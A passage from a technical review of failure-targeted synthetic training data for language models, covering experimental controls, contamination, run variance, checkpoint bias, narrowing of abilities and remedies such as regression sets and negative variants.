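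Some of the other differences are hard to trust. On CaseHOLD, shuffling words in the seeds beat adding almost 200 real court cases by 25 points. Short training may partly explain the erratic scores. With batches of 128 and three passes, 100 seeds give the student only three updates, so the "seeds only" students had hardly started to learn. Results were also unstable at this scale. In a separate TREC experiment, raising the number of real seeds from 60 to 90 lifted plain fine-tuning from 26.2% to 80.8%.

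### A null result and newer models

The most carefully controlled test of targeting comes from image recognition and showed no benefit. Dobhal and Singh (2026), in *Concentration, Not Uncertainty*, trained models to outline camouflaged animals, using a generator to make extra training images by painting new backgrounds around real animals. They divided 4,040 unlabelled photographs into 75 clusters and allocated most of the 1,000 added images to clusters where the model was least certain.

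With eight training runs per condition, targeting beat random allocation by 0.0024 on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeated runs of the same condition varied so much that only a gap above 0.0069 could be distinguished from noise. After only three runs per condition, the gap was about twice as large, at 0.0050.

They then kept the uneven allocation but changed which clusters received the most images. Giving most images to the clusters that were easiest for the model produced the highest average score on both model designs and both test sets, although the difference was within the noise. Allocating images by the model's true errors on the test set, which no real pipeline would know, didn't help either. A classifier could tell a targeted training set from a random one, but it did just as well after they shuffled the uncertainty scores, because it was detecting the concentration of images in a few clusters.

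The experiment was sensitive enough to detect a gap of 0.0197 over a baseline that Dobhal and Singh expected to be worse, but it can't rule out a small benefit of up to about 0.0067. The result also doesn't carry over directly to language models, because a new background is a much smaller change than a new mathematics problem, and uncertainty is not the same as failure. But the shuffled control would work equally well for STAT's skill profiles or the topic budgets in SwS.

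Most of the student models in SwS, STAT and SvS date from 2024, so newer evidence is useful even when its controls are weaker. *AutoSFT* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly revises a fine-tuning set. When the agent could write new examples as well as select existing ones, its best score rose from 78.2% to 81.6% on IFEval and from 49.0% to 52.0% on IFBench, two tests of following precise instructions. The score for one skill, repeating the prompt before answering, stayed near 40% for eight rounds, then rose to 75.6% in the round that added a batch of examples for it.

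That jump is good evidence that practice on a named skill can fix a weakness in it. The skill is one of the instruction types that IFEval tests, so the jump is weaker evidence about wider ability. *AutoSFT* also notes that new data becomes valuable only once selection stops improving the mix, which fits the small benefit STAT got from writing new questions.

*Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* reports that its synthetic examples improved GRPO training by four to eight points in three comparisons with matched training budgets. Its comparison with randomly seeded synthesis changed the model's prompts but not its weights, so the GRPO gains include the effects of extra data and a strong teacher.

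MagicBeanStalk's matched comparison with direct variants used a stronger student. But both sets of new problems came from hard seeds, so the comparison doesn't test whether hard seeds work better than random ones.

### Leaks, repeated runs and checkpoint choice

Contamination means that the training data contains test problems or close copies of them. If the student was trained on them before the experiment began, the baseline and the targeted student benefit equally at first. The more serious risk for a study of targeting is that a teacher has memorized test problems and generates versions of them for only one student.

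A simple search for copied test items can miss most of them. Dobhal and Singh found that 50 of the 76 images in a standard test set also appeared in common training data. The usual check for identical files had found none because the copies were in another format. A reworded problem is the equivalent in text. Lee and colleagues counted the words that synthetic and test examples share, which would catch a lightly edited coat problem but not one that applies the same percentages to a water tank.

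Tests published after the models came out are safer. For SwS, AIME 2025 qualifies because the exam took place after the release of both the 7-billion-parameter student's base model and the model that wrote its training problems. Over 32 attempts, this student gained 12.0 points on AIME 2025 and 3.8 on AIME 2024. If memorised problems explained the gains, the larger one would probably have been on AIME 2024.

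Averaging 32 attempts removes much of the luck in answering, but not the luck in training. Two runs with the same data can end with different students because the order of problems and the sampled rollouts differ. The main SwS and STAT tables give one result per method, with no measure of this variation. If scores from repeated runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the number of runs each method needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$ is roughly

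$$n \approx 16\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

If the standard deviation between runs is one point, detecting a one-point difference takes about 16 runs per method, and detecting a two-point difference takes four. Few laboratories will train a 32-billion-parameter model 16 times, so they often won't be able to tell whether small differences between targeting methods are real. Smaller student models are more practical for testing the effect of targeting.

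Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score adds another bias. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring one will look about 1.5 points better than it is. With three checkpoints, it will look about 0.8 points better. A method with more checkpoints to choose from therefore has an unfair advantage.

### A checklist for reading or designing a study

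If the budget allows only one extra training run, the most informative control is the same pipeline seeded with randomly chosen problems instead of ones the model failed. This keeps the teacher, the number of problems and the filters the same.

1. Check what the baseline trained on. More steps on the original problems control only for the length of training.
2. Give each student the same number of new problems, updates and rollouts.
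3. Use the same models to write and answer both sets of problems.
4. Match the solve rates at the start, and record how many problems still get mixed marks as training goes on.
5. Keep the uneven split between skills but shuffle which skills get the most problems.
6. Compare gains on targeted and untargeted skills that started at similar scores, and check whether the gains simply follow the teacher's strengths.
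7. Include a student trained on more real problems, if any are available.
8. Recalculate the average without tests of 30 or 40 problems, unless the scores come from many attempts.
9. Repeat the training at least three times, and more often if the expected difference is small.
10. Choose checkpoints and learning rates on separate problems, with the same number of options for every method.
11. Search the new problems for reworded test questions, and include a test that is newer than all the models involved.

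## Checking for a narrowed range of tasks

A student can beat every control on its target skill and still get worse at other skills. Three kinds of loss of ability need separate checks, because each can happen without the others.

| What narrows | An example with percentage problems | How to measure it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The training problems | After several rounds, nearly every new problem is about a price that rises and falls | Count problems by topic and answer format, and the share that repeat earlier ones |
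| The student's solution methods | The student always multiplies 1.2 by 0.8 and no longer works through the prices one at a time | Pass@k at large k, and the number of different methods in a sample of correct solutions |
| Abilities outside the target | The student handles percentages well but gives whole-number answers to questions about fractions | Scores before and after training on tests unrelated to the new problems |

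### Whole-number answers in SvS

The clearest case is SvS, in which the student writes variants of problems it sometimes solves, and each variant keeps the original problem's answer. Liang and colleagues ran it on DAPO-17k, where every answer is a whole number.

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | AMC23 | MATH-500 | Gaokao | OlympiadBench | Average of nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
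| None | 13.3 | 65.0 | 82.6 | 73.2 | 49.2 | 49.0 |
| RLVR on DAPO-17k | 33.3 | 82.5 | 87.0 | 78.7 | 54.8 | 58.6 |
| SvS on DAPO-17k | 53.3 | 82.5 | 75.6 | 62.9 | 45.9 | 57.9 |
| SvS on DAPO-17k plus 8,000 open-ended problems | 50.0 | 87.5 | 88.6 | 79.2 | 59.9 | 62.8 |

*Accuracy (%) with one attempt per problem. Gaokao is a set of Chinese university entrance questions.*

SvS scored 20 points higher than ordinary RLVR on AIME 2024, but 11.4 points lower on MATH-500 and 15.8 points lower on Gaokao. On MATH-500 and Gaokao, it also scored below the untrained model. Its average was only 0.7 points lower than ordinary RLVR's, so these differences can't be seen from the average alone.

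The loss on MATH-500 is more certain than the gain on AIME. The 20-point gain on AIME is a difference of six problems on a single attempt, and the lead was 10.5 points over 32 attempts. The loss on MATH-500 is 57 problems.

The pattern fits Liang and colleagues' explanation that the student overfitted to whole-number answers. AIME and AMC23 have whole-number answers, and SvS did at least as well as RLVR on both. RLVR on the same 17,000 problems didn't cause this damage, so the original data can't be the whole cause. SvS added more problems with whole-number answers, because each variant kept the answer to its original problem. When Liang and colleagues ran SvS on MATH-12k, whose answers take many forms, it beat RLVR on all nine benchmarks.

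The student may not have forgotten any mathematics. Competition problems often turn a fraction *m*/*n* into a whole number by asking for *m* + *n*. A student that has learned to do this by habit could correctly work out that the coat ends up at 24/25 of its first price, then add 24 and 25 and answer 49. Counting the wrong MATH-500 answers that fit this pattern would show how many errors come from the habit rather than from a lost skill.

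Adding 8,000 problems with open-ended answers brought the scores back, but the model solved one fewer problem on each AIME exam. The table has no ordinary RLVR run on the enlarged set, so the 4.2-point lead over RLVR in the last column combines the effects of SvS and the 8,000 extra problems. Some of the recovery may also come from new mathematics instead of new answer formats. A run with 8,000 extra problems with whole-number answers would help separate the effects of mathematics and format.

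### More routes to an answer, fewer kinds of answer

By other measures, SvS kept the student's range wider than RLVR did. One of these is entropy, which measures how uncertain the student is about the next token:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of token *i*. With two possible tokens, the entropy is 0.69 if they are equally likely and 0.06 if one of them has a 99% chance. Low entropy throughout a solution means repeated attempts will be nearly identical. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, entropy fell steadily during ordinary RLVR and stayed roughly stable with SvS.

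Fresh problems seem to be the reason, since a student that keeps seeing the same problems can earn its reward by repeating remembered solutions. A preliminary experiment added 36,000 reworded problems to MATH-12k and replaced them with similar ones at step 300. Entropy fell more slowly than with MATH-12k alone, then began to rise after the swap. Pass@32 also improved, especially around the swap.

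Stable entropy alone is weak evidence that diversity has been preserved, because a student can vary its wording while using one method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) found that a word-based measure of diversity stayed level or rose while diversity of meaning fell. Pass@k is harder to raise by rewording alone. On AIME, SvS stayed ahead of both RLVR and the untrained model with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On MATH-500, RLVR fell below the untrained model at large k, but SvS did not.

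Liang and colleagues also tested the students trained on DAPO-17k on nine general benchmarks. The average was 73.4% before training, 73.0% after RLVR and 73.8% after SvS. Nearly all of the SvS gain came from one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, and scores on the other eight barely changed. There was no general decline, but these tests could hardly have revealed the whole-number problem, because most are multiple choice, one requires code, and none requires a fraction as the final answer.

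The two sets of results are compatible. The student can reach £48 by several routes on variants of the coat problem, and training rewards every route that works, which keeps solution methods varied. No variant rewards an answer of 24/25, so the range of answers can shrink at the same time. Pass@k on AIME measures only the effect on solution methods.

### Whether RLVR shrinks pass@k

Any RLVR, targeted or not, may narrow the range of solution methods a model uses. Yang's re-examination of public models found a clear fall in pass@k less often than earlier reports suggested. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) treats the fall as real and argues that, without outside help, RLVR mostly shifts probability between solutions the student already produces. This helps on easy problems, but on problems at the edge of the student's ability, a small sample of attempts can push the student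 towards the wrong solution.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems instead of the average. During ordinary RLVR, some problems that the student couldn't solve in 256 attempts became solvable, but others became unsolvable, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. Restricting updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above its starting level on two benchmarks. Updates on problems with more successes could lower pass@256, with larger declines at higher success counts. Ordinary GRPO gives no update when every attempt in a group fails, so the restricted version must group or score attempts differently.

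Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for 512 steps on a full MATH training set, only its hard problems, or only its easy ones, after removing problems that stayed unsolved.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| All | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
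| Hard | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |
| Easy | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |

*Pass@128 (%). Minerva is a set of quantitative science and mathematics questions.*

Training on hard problems mainly avoided a loss. It left the average almost the same as the untrained model's, while the other two averages fell by two to three points. When Nguyen and colleagues continued training on hard problems alone to 2,048 steps, the student learned to solve new problems but forgot easier ones. Its pass@128 kept rising on the problems that the untrained model had never solved, but declined overall.

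An overall score doesn't show how many problems the student gained and how many it lost. Suppose the untrained student solves 150 of 200 test problems within 128 attempts. After training, it solves 12 of the other 50 but loses 15 of the original 150. Pass@128 falls from 75% to 73.5%, which looks as if the student learned nothing. Reporting the 12 and the 15 separately is more informative. The untrained student needs a second set of 128 attempts for comparison, because it would also gain and lose a few problems by luck.

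These results are fairly encouraging for targeted synthesis, which concentrates on problems the student finds hard. They are also a reason not to train on such problems alone for long. Help from a teacher may extend the range further. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes giving the student a little guidance on problems near its limit, then using RLVR once it earns some reward, and reports that the limit moved. Zhu and Han found something similar using partial solutions as hints.

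### How a task type disappears

A pipeline can also narrow its training set without anyone intending it. The diagnosis records only failures the verifier can grade, and the filters apply the same limit to new problems. The next round starts from those problems and applies the same checks, so it is even less likely to include whatever the first round missed.

In an invented set of 1,000 problems, 600 have whole-number answers, 300 have fractions as answers and 100 require proofs. The student solves 80% of the whole-number problems and 50% of the fraction problems, and its ability never changes. In each round, the pipeline does the following.

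1. It looks for failures with a confirmed answer. The student fails 120 whole-number problems and the pipeline confirms them all. The student fails 150 fractions, but the pipeline confirms only 60, because its checker treats "1/2" and "0.5" as a disagreement. It can't mark proofs at all.
2. It writes ten candidates for each confirmed failure, which makes 1,200 with whole-number answers and 600 with fractions.
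3. It keeps half of the whole-number candidates and a quarter of the fractions, for the same reason. That leaves 600 and 150.
4. It builds the next set of 1,000 problems in those proportions.

| Round | Whole numbers | Fractions | Proofs | Score on problems the checker can mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 600 | 300 | 100 | 70% |
| 1 | 800 | 200 | 0 | 74% |
| 2 | 889 | 111 | 0 | 77% |
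| 3 | 941 | 59 | 0 | 78% |
| 4 | 970 | 30 | 0 | 79% |

Proofs disappear immediately. The ratio of fraction problems to whole-number problems halves every round, even though the student is weaker at fractions and the pipeline is supposed to target weaknesses. The score in the last column rises by nine points because the test contains fewer hard questions each round. Anyone who measures progress on each round's own problems would mistake this rise for learning.

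With a checker that recognised equivalent forms, the same targeting would increase the share of fractions. The proofs would still disappear.

Real pipelines contain parts of this loop. In the *Xiaomi-OCR-0 Technical Report*, a document region can become a candidate for failure analysis only if the expert models largely agree on its transcription. Regions on which they disagree go through automatic correction, and the pipeline withholds those that remain unresolved. People check some of the withheld regions, so a few difficult cases can re-enter the pipeline. A purely automatic pipeline can't recover cases this way, so it should at least count what it discards, by topic and answer format.

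### Repetition over rounds

Problems may become repetitive even when the checker can mark them. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied this in R-Zero, where one model writes problems for another. R-Zero penalises questions that share too many words with others in the same batch. That penalty fell during training, which suggested growing variety. But when GPT-4o compared new questions with the most similar earlier ones, the share it labelled as repeats rose from 71% to 84%.

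The student's mathematics average rose from 42.6% to 49.1% in three rounds, then fell to 42.9% after five. A larger student's average fell much less, from 54.7% to 53.1%. Repetition probably caused only part of the decline, because R-Zero also relies on majority-vote answers.

R-Zero's penalty compares only the wording of problems in the current batch, so it can miss repetition across batches and problems that use different words for the same calculation. The coat problem and the problem about a town's population, for example, share few words, but both require calculating *x*(1 + *p*)(1 − *p*). *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also reports that useful variety stops growing early in this kind of training and that word-based measures don't detect this.

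Li and colleagues address both gaps. A coding model turns each question into a short program with generic variable names, and they compare embeddings of the programs. They also store the embeddings from every earlier round. If a new question's highest similarity to any stored question is *m* and its average similarity to all of them is *a*, the writer loses

$$P = \tfrac12\max(0,\ m - 0.5) + \tfrac12\max(0,\ a - 0.25)$$

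A question with *m* = 0.9 and *a* = 0.35 loses 0.25, which is half the largest reward it could earn for difficulty.

With both changes, the share of repeats fell from 59% to 53%, and the smaller student reached 52.6% after five rounds. The student reached 49.6% without the memory of earlier rounds and 50.5% without the comparison of programs. If those runs also lasted five rounds, either change alone prevented most of the collapse.

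The penalty would need adjusting for targeted synthesis, which involves deliberately writing many problems for the same skill. Penalising every program that resembles an earlier one would discourage the writer from producing problems for the weakness it is meant to address. A better rule would first set a quota for each skill, then penalise near-copies within that quota.

Diagnosing a student model's weaknesses may itself make the new questions more varied. In TTSR, the method for training on a test's own questions, He and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether each new question changed the structure of the original. For MATH-500, it judged that 78% did when the question writer used a description of the student's weakness, compared with 41% when it didn't. For AIME 2025, the shares were 46% and 22%. Removing TTSR's similarity penalty lowered scores by 1.4 to 2.7 points on four benchmarks, although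 the penalty compares only word sequences.

### Forgetting outside the target

Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a student's range of tasks faster than RLVR, even while its general score rises. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a student fine-tuned only on counterexamples to false theorems. The student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 55%, but its ability to recognise a true theorem fell to zero because every theorem it had trained on had a counterexample.

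The paper argues that this is different from ordinary forgetting. Reinforcement learning with a changed reward for abstaining (declining to offer a counterexample) raised recognition of true theorems to 66%, compared with 27% before fine-tuning, even though the training data still contained no true theorems. Two reward designs with the same data and starting checkpoint differed by 33 points, so the reward clearly mattered. But the experiment deliberately left out the simplest remedy, mixing in some true theorems, which might have worked as well.

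Fine-tuning can also narrow the range of answers a model gives within the target task. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) tested this with board games, where several moves can be equally good. Ordinary fine-tuning made the student more accurate but often reduced the variety of its moves more than the accuracy gain required. Training on several of the best moves in each position kept more variety at similar accuracy. The study covers small games and mainly one family of models. The equivalent for mathematics would be training on two or three different correct solutions to each new problem.

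Nguyen and colleagues offer a possible reason for the difference between the two kinds of training. They compared the internal features of public models before and after training and found that supervised fine-tuning changed them much more than RLVR, which changed them little. The comparison wasn't controlled, because the models had different training data and possibly very different amounts of it. Still, it suggests that a pipeline using supervised fine-tuning needs earlier and more frequent checks.

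### Marking where a correction stops

The student that found counterexamples everywhere had learned a correction but not when to apply it. The student in the coat example could make the same mistake by always answering slightly less than the starting price.

To prevent this, Forge, the system in *Failure-Guided Co-Evolution of Prompts and Training Data* (September 2026), writes four kinds of variant for each failure. Here they are for the coat problem.

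| Kind | Purpose | New problem | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | The correction applies in a new setting | A £200 bike goes up by 10%, then down by 10%. What does it cost? | £198 |
| Negative | The correction does not apply | A £50 coat goes up by £10, then down by £10. What does it cost? | £50 |
| Boundary | One changed condition alters the answer | A £50 coat goes up by 20%, then the shop takes off 20% of the original price. What does it cost? | £50 |
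| Stress | Irrelevant details get in the way | A £50 coat, which cost £65 last year, goes up by 20% and then down by 20%. Scarves fall by 15%. What does the coat cost? | £48 |

An example from a Forge run shows why negative variants matter. A question about the actor who played Marty McFly had the reference answer "Michael Andrew Fox", and the model answered "Michael J. Fox". Forge recorded this as a failure to give the name in the required form, though the model had identified the right person and the fault arguably lies with the reference answer. Practice on positive variants alone would have taught the model to give birth names everywhere. The negative variant asked for the professional name of an actress born Caryn Elaine Johnson, which is "Whoopi Goldberg".

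Adding the four kinds of variant to failure-guided synthesis raised the average on eight benchmarks from 68.2% to 72.2%. That test changed only the model's prompts, and it added all four kinds together, so the contribution of negative variants is unknown. Failures became more evenly spread across kinds from one round to the next. On AppWorld, the most common kind of failure was at first 20 times as frequent as the rarest, and later 6 times. But the number of kinds of failure fell from 21 to 10 on AppWorld and rose from 5 to 12 on AIME 2025, so the more even spread doesn't show whether the range of failures was growing or shrinking.

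In a small project, making two of every ten new problems negative or boundary variants would be an easy precaution. These variants should stay in the set even if the student already solves most of them.

### Protecting the range during training

**Original data.** R-Diverse draws 30% of each round's training set from earlier rounds, and removing those problems lowered performance by 1.4 points. TTSR keeps all the original questions in every round. In the invented example above, filling half of each set with the original mix would stop fractions from falling below 15%. But old problems can preserve only the kinds of task they contain. SvS, for example, trained on its original problems at every step, but those had whole-number answers too.

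**Varied formats.** The 8,000 open-ended problems are the best evidence for this remedy, although the control is missing. A pipeline can also vary the form of the answer without new data. For the coat problem, the answer could be the final price (£48), the fraction of the first price (24/25), the percentage lost (4%) or a formula for any starting price *P* (0.96*P*). A program can compute the first three. The formula needs a checker that accepts equivalent expressions, and it's best to test that checker before writing thousands of problems that depend on it.

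The Xiaomi pipeline sets quotas for groups of similar images. Large groups get a share in proportion to their size, and small groups can have their examples repeated, which protects rare layouts. A ceiling on each topic's share keeps one weakness from dominating the new problems, though a tight ceiling weakens the targeting. No experiment here isolates the effect of quotas or ceilings. A ceiling of about 40% for any one topic seems a reasonable start, with a minimum of a few percent for every topic the student still needs.

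A regression set contains tasks that the student could do before training and should still be able to do afterwards. It should cover every answer format and task type that matters to the project, including those the pipeline's verifier can't grade. For example, people may have to grade 30 or 40 proofs by hand. As with any test set, the questions must not be used anywhere else in the pipeline.

The size of the set limits how small a loss it can detect. With 500 problems and an accuracy of 85%, one score has a standard error of 1.6 points, and two independent scores must differ by about 4.4 points to be distinguishable from chance. Using the same questions before and after training makes somewhat smaller differences detectable. The 11-point loss on MATH-500 would have been obvious, but a two-point loss could easily go unnoticed. If the set has only 50 fraction problems, even a ten-point loss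 on fractions could be mistaken for chance variation, so the formats most at risk need the most questions.
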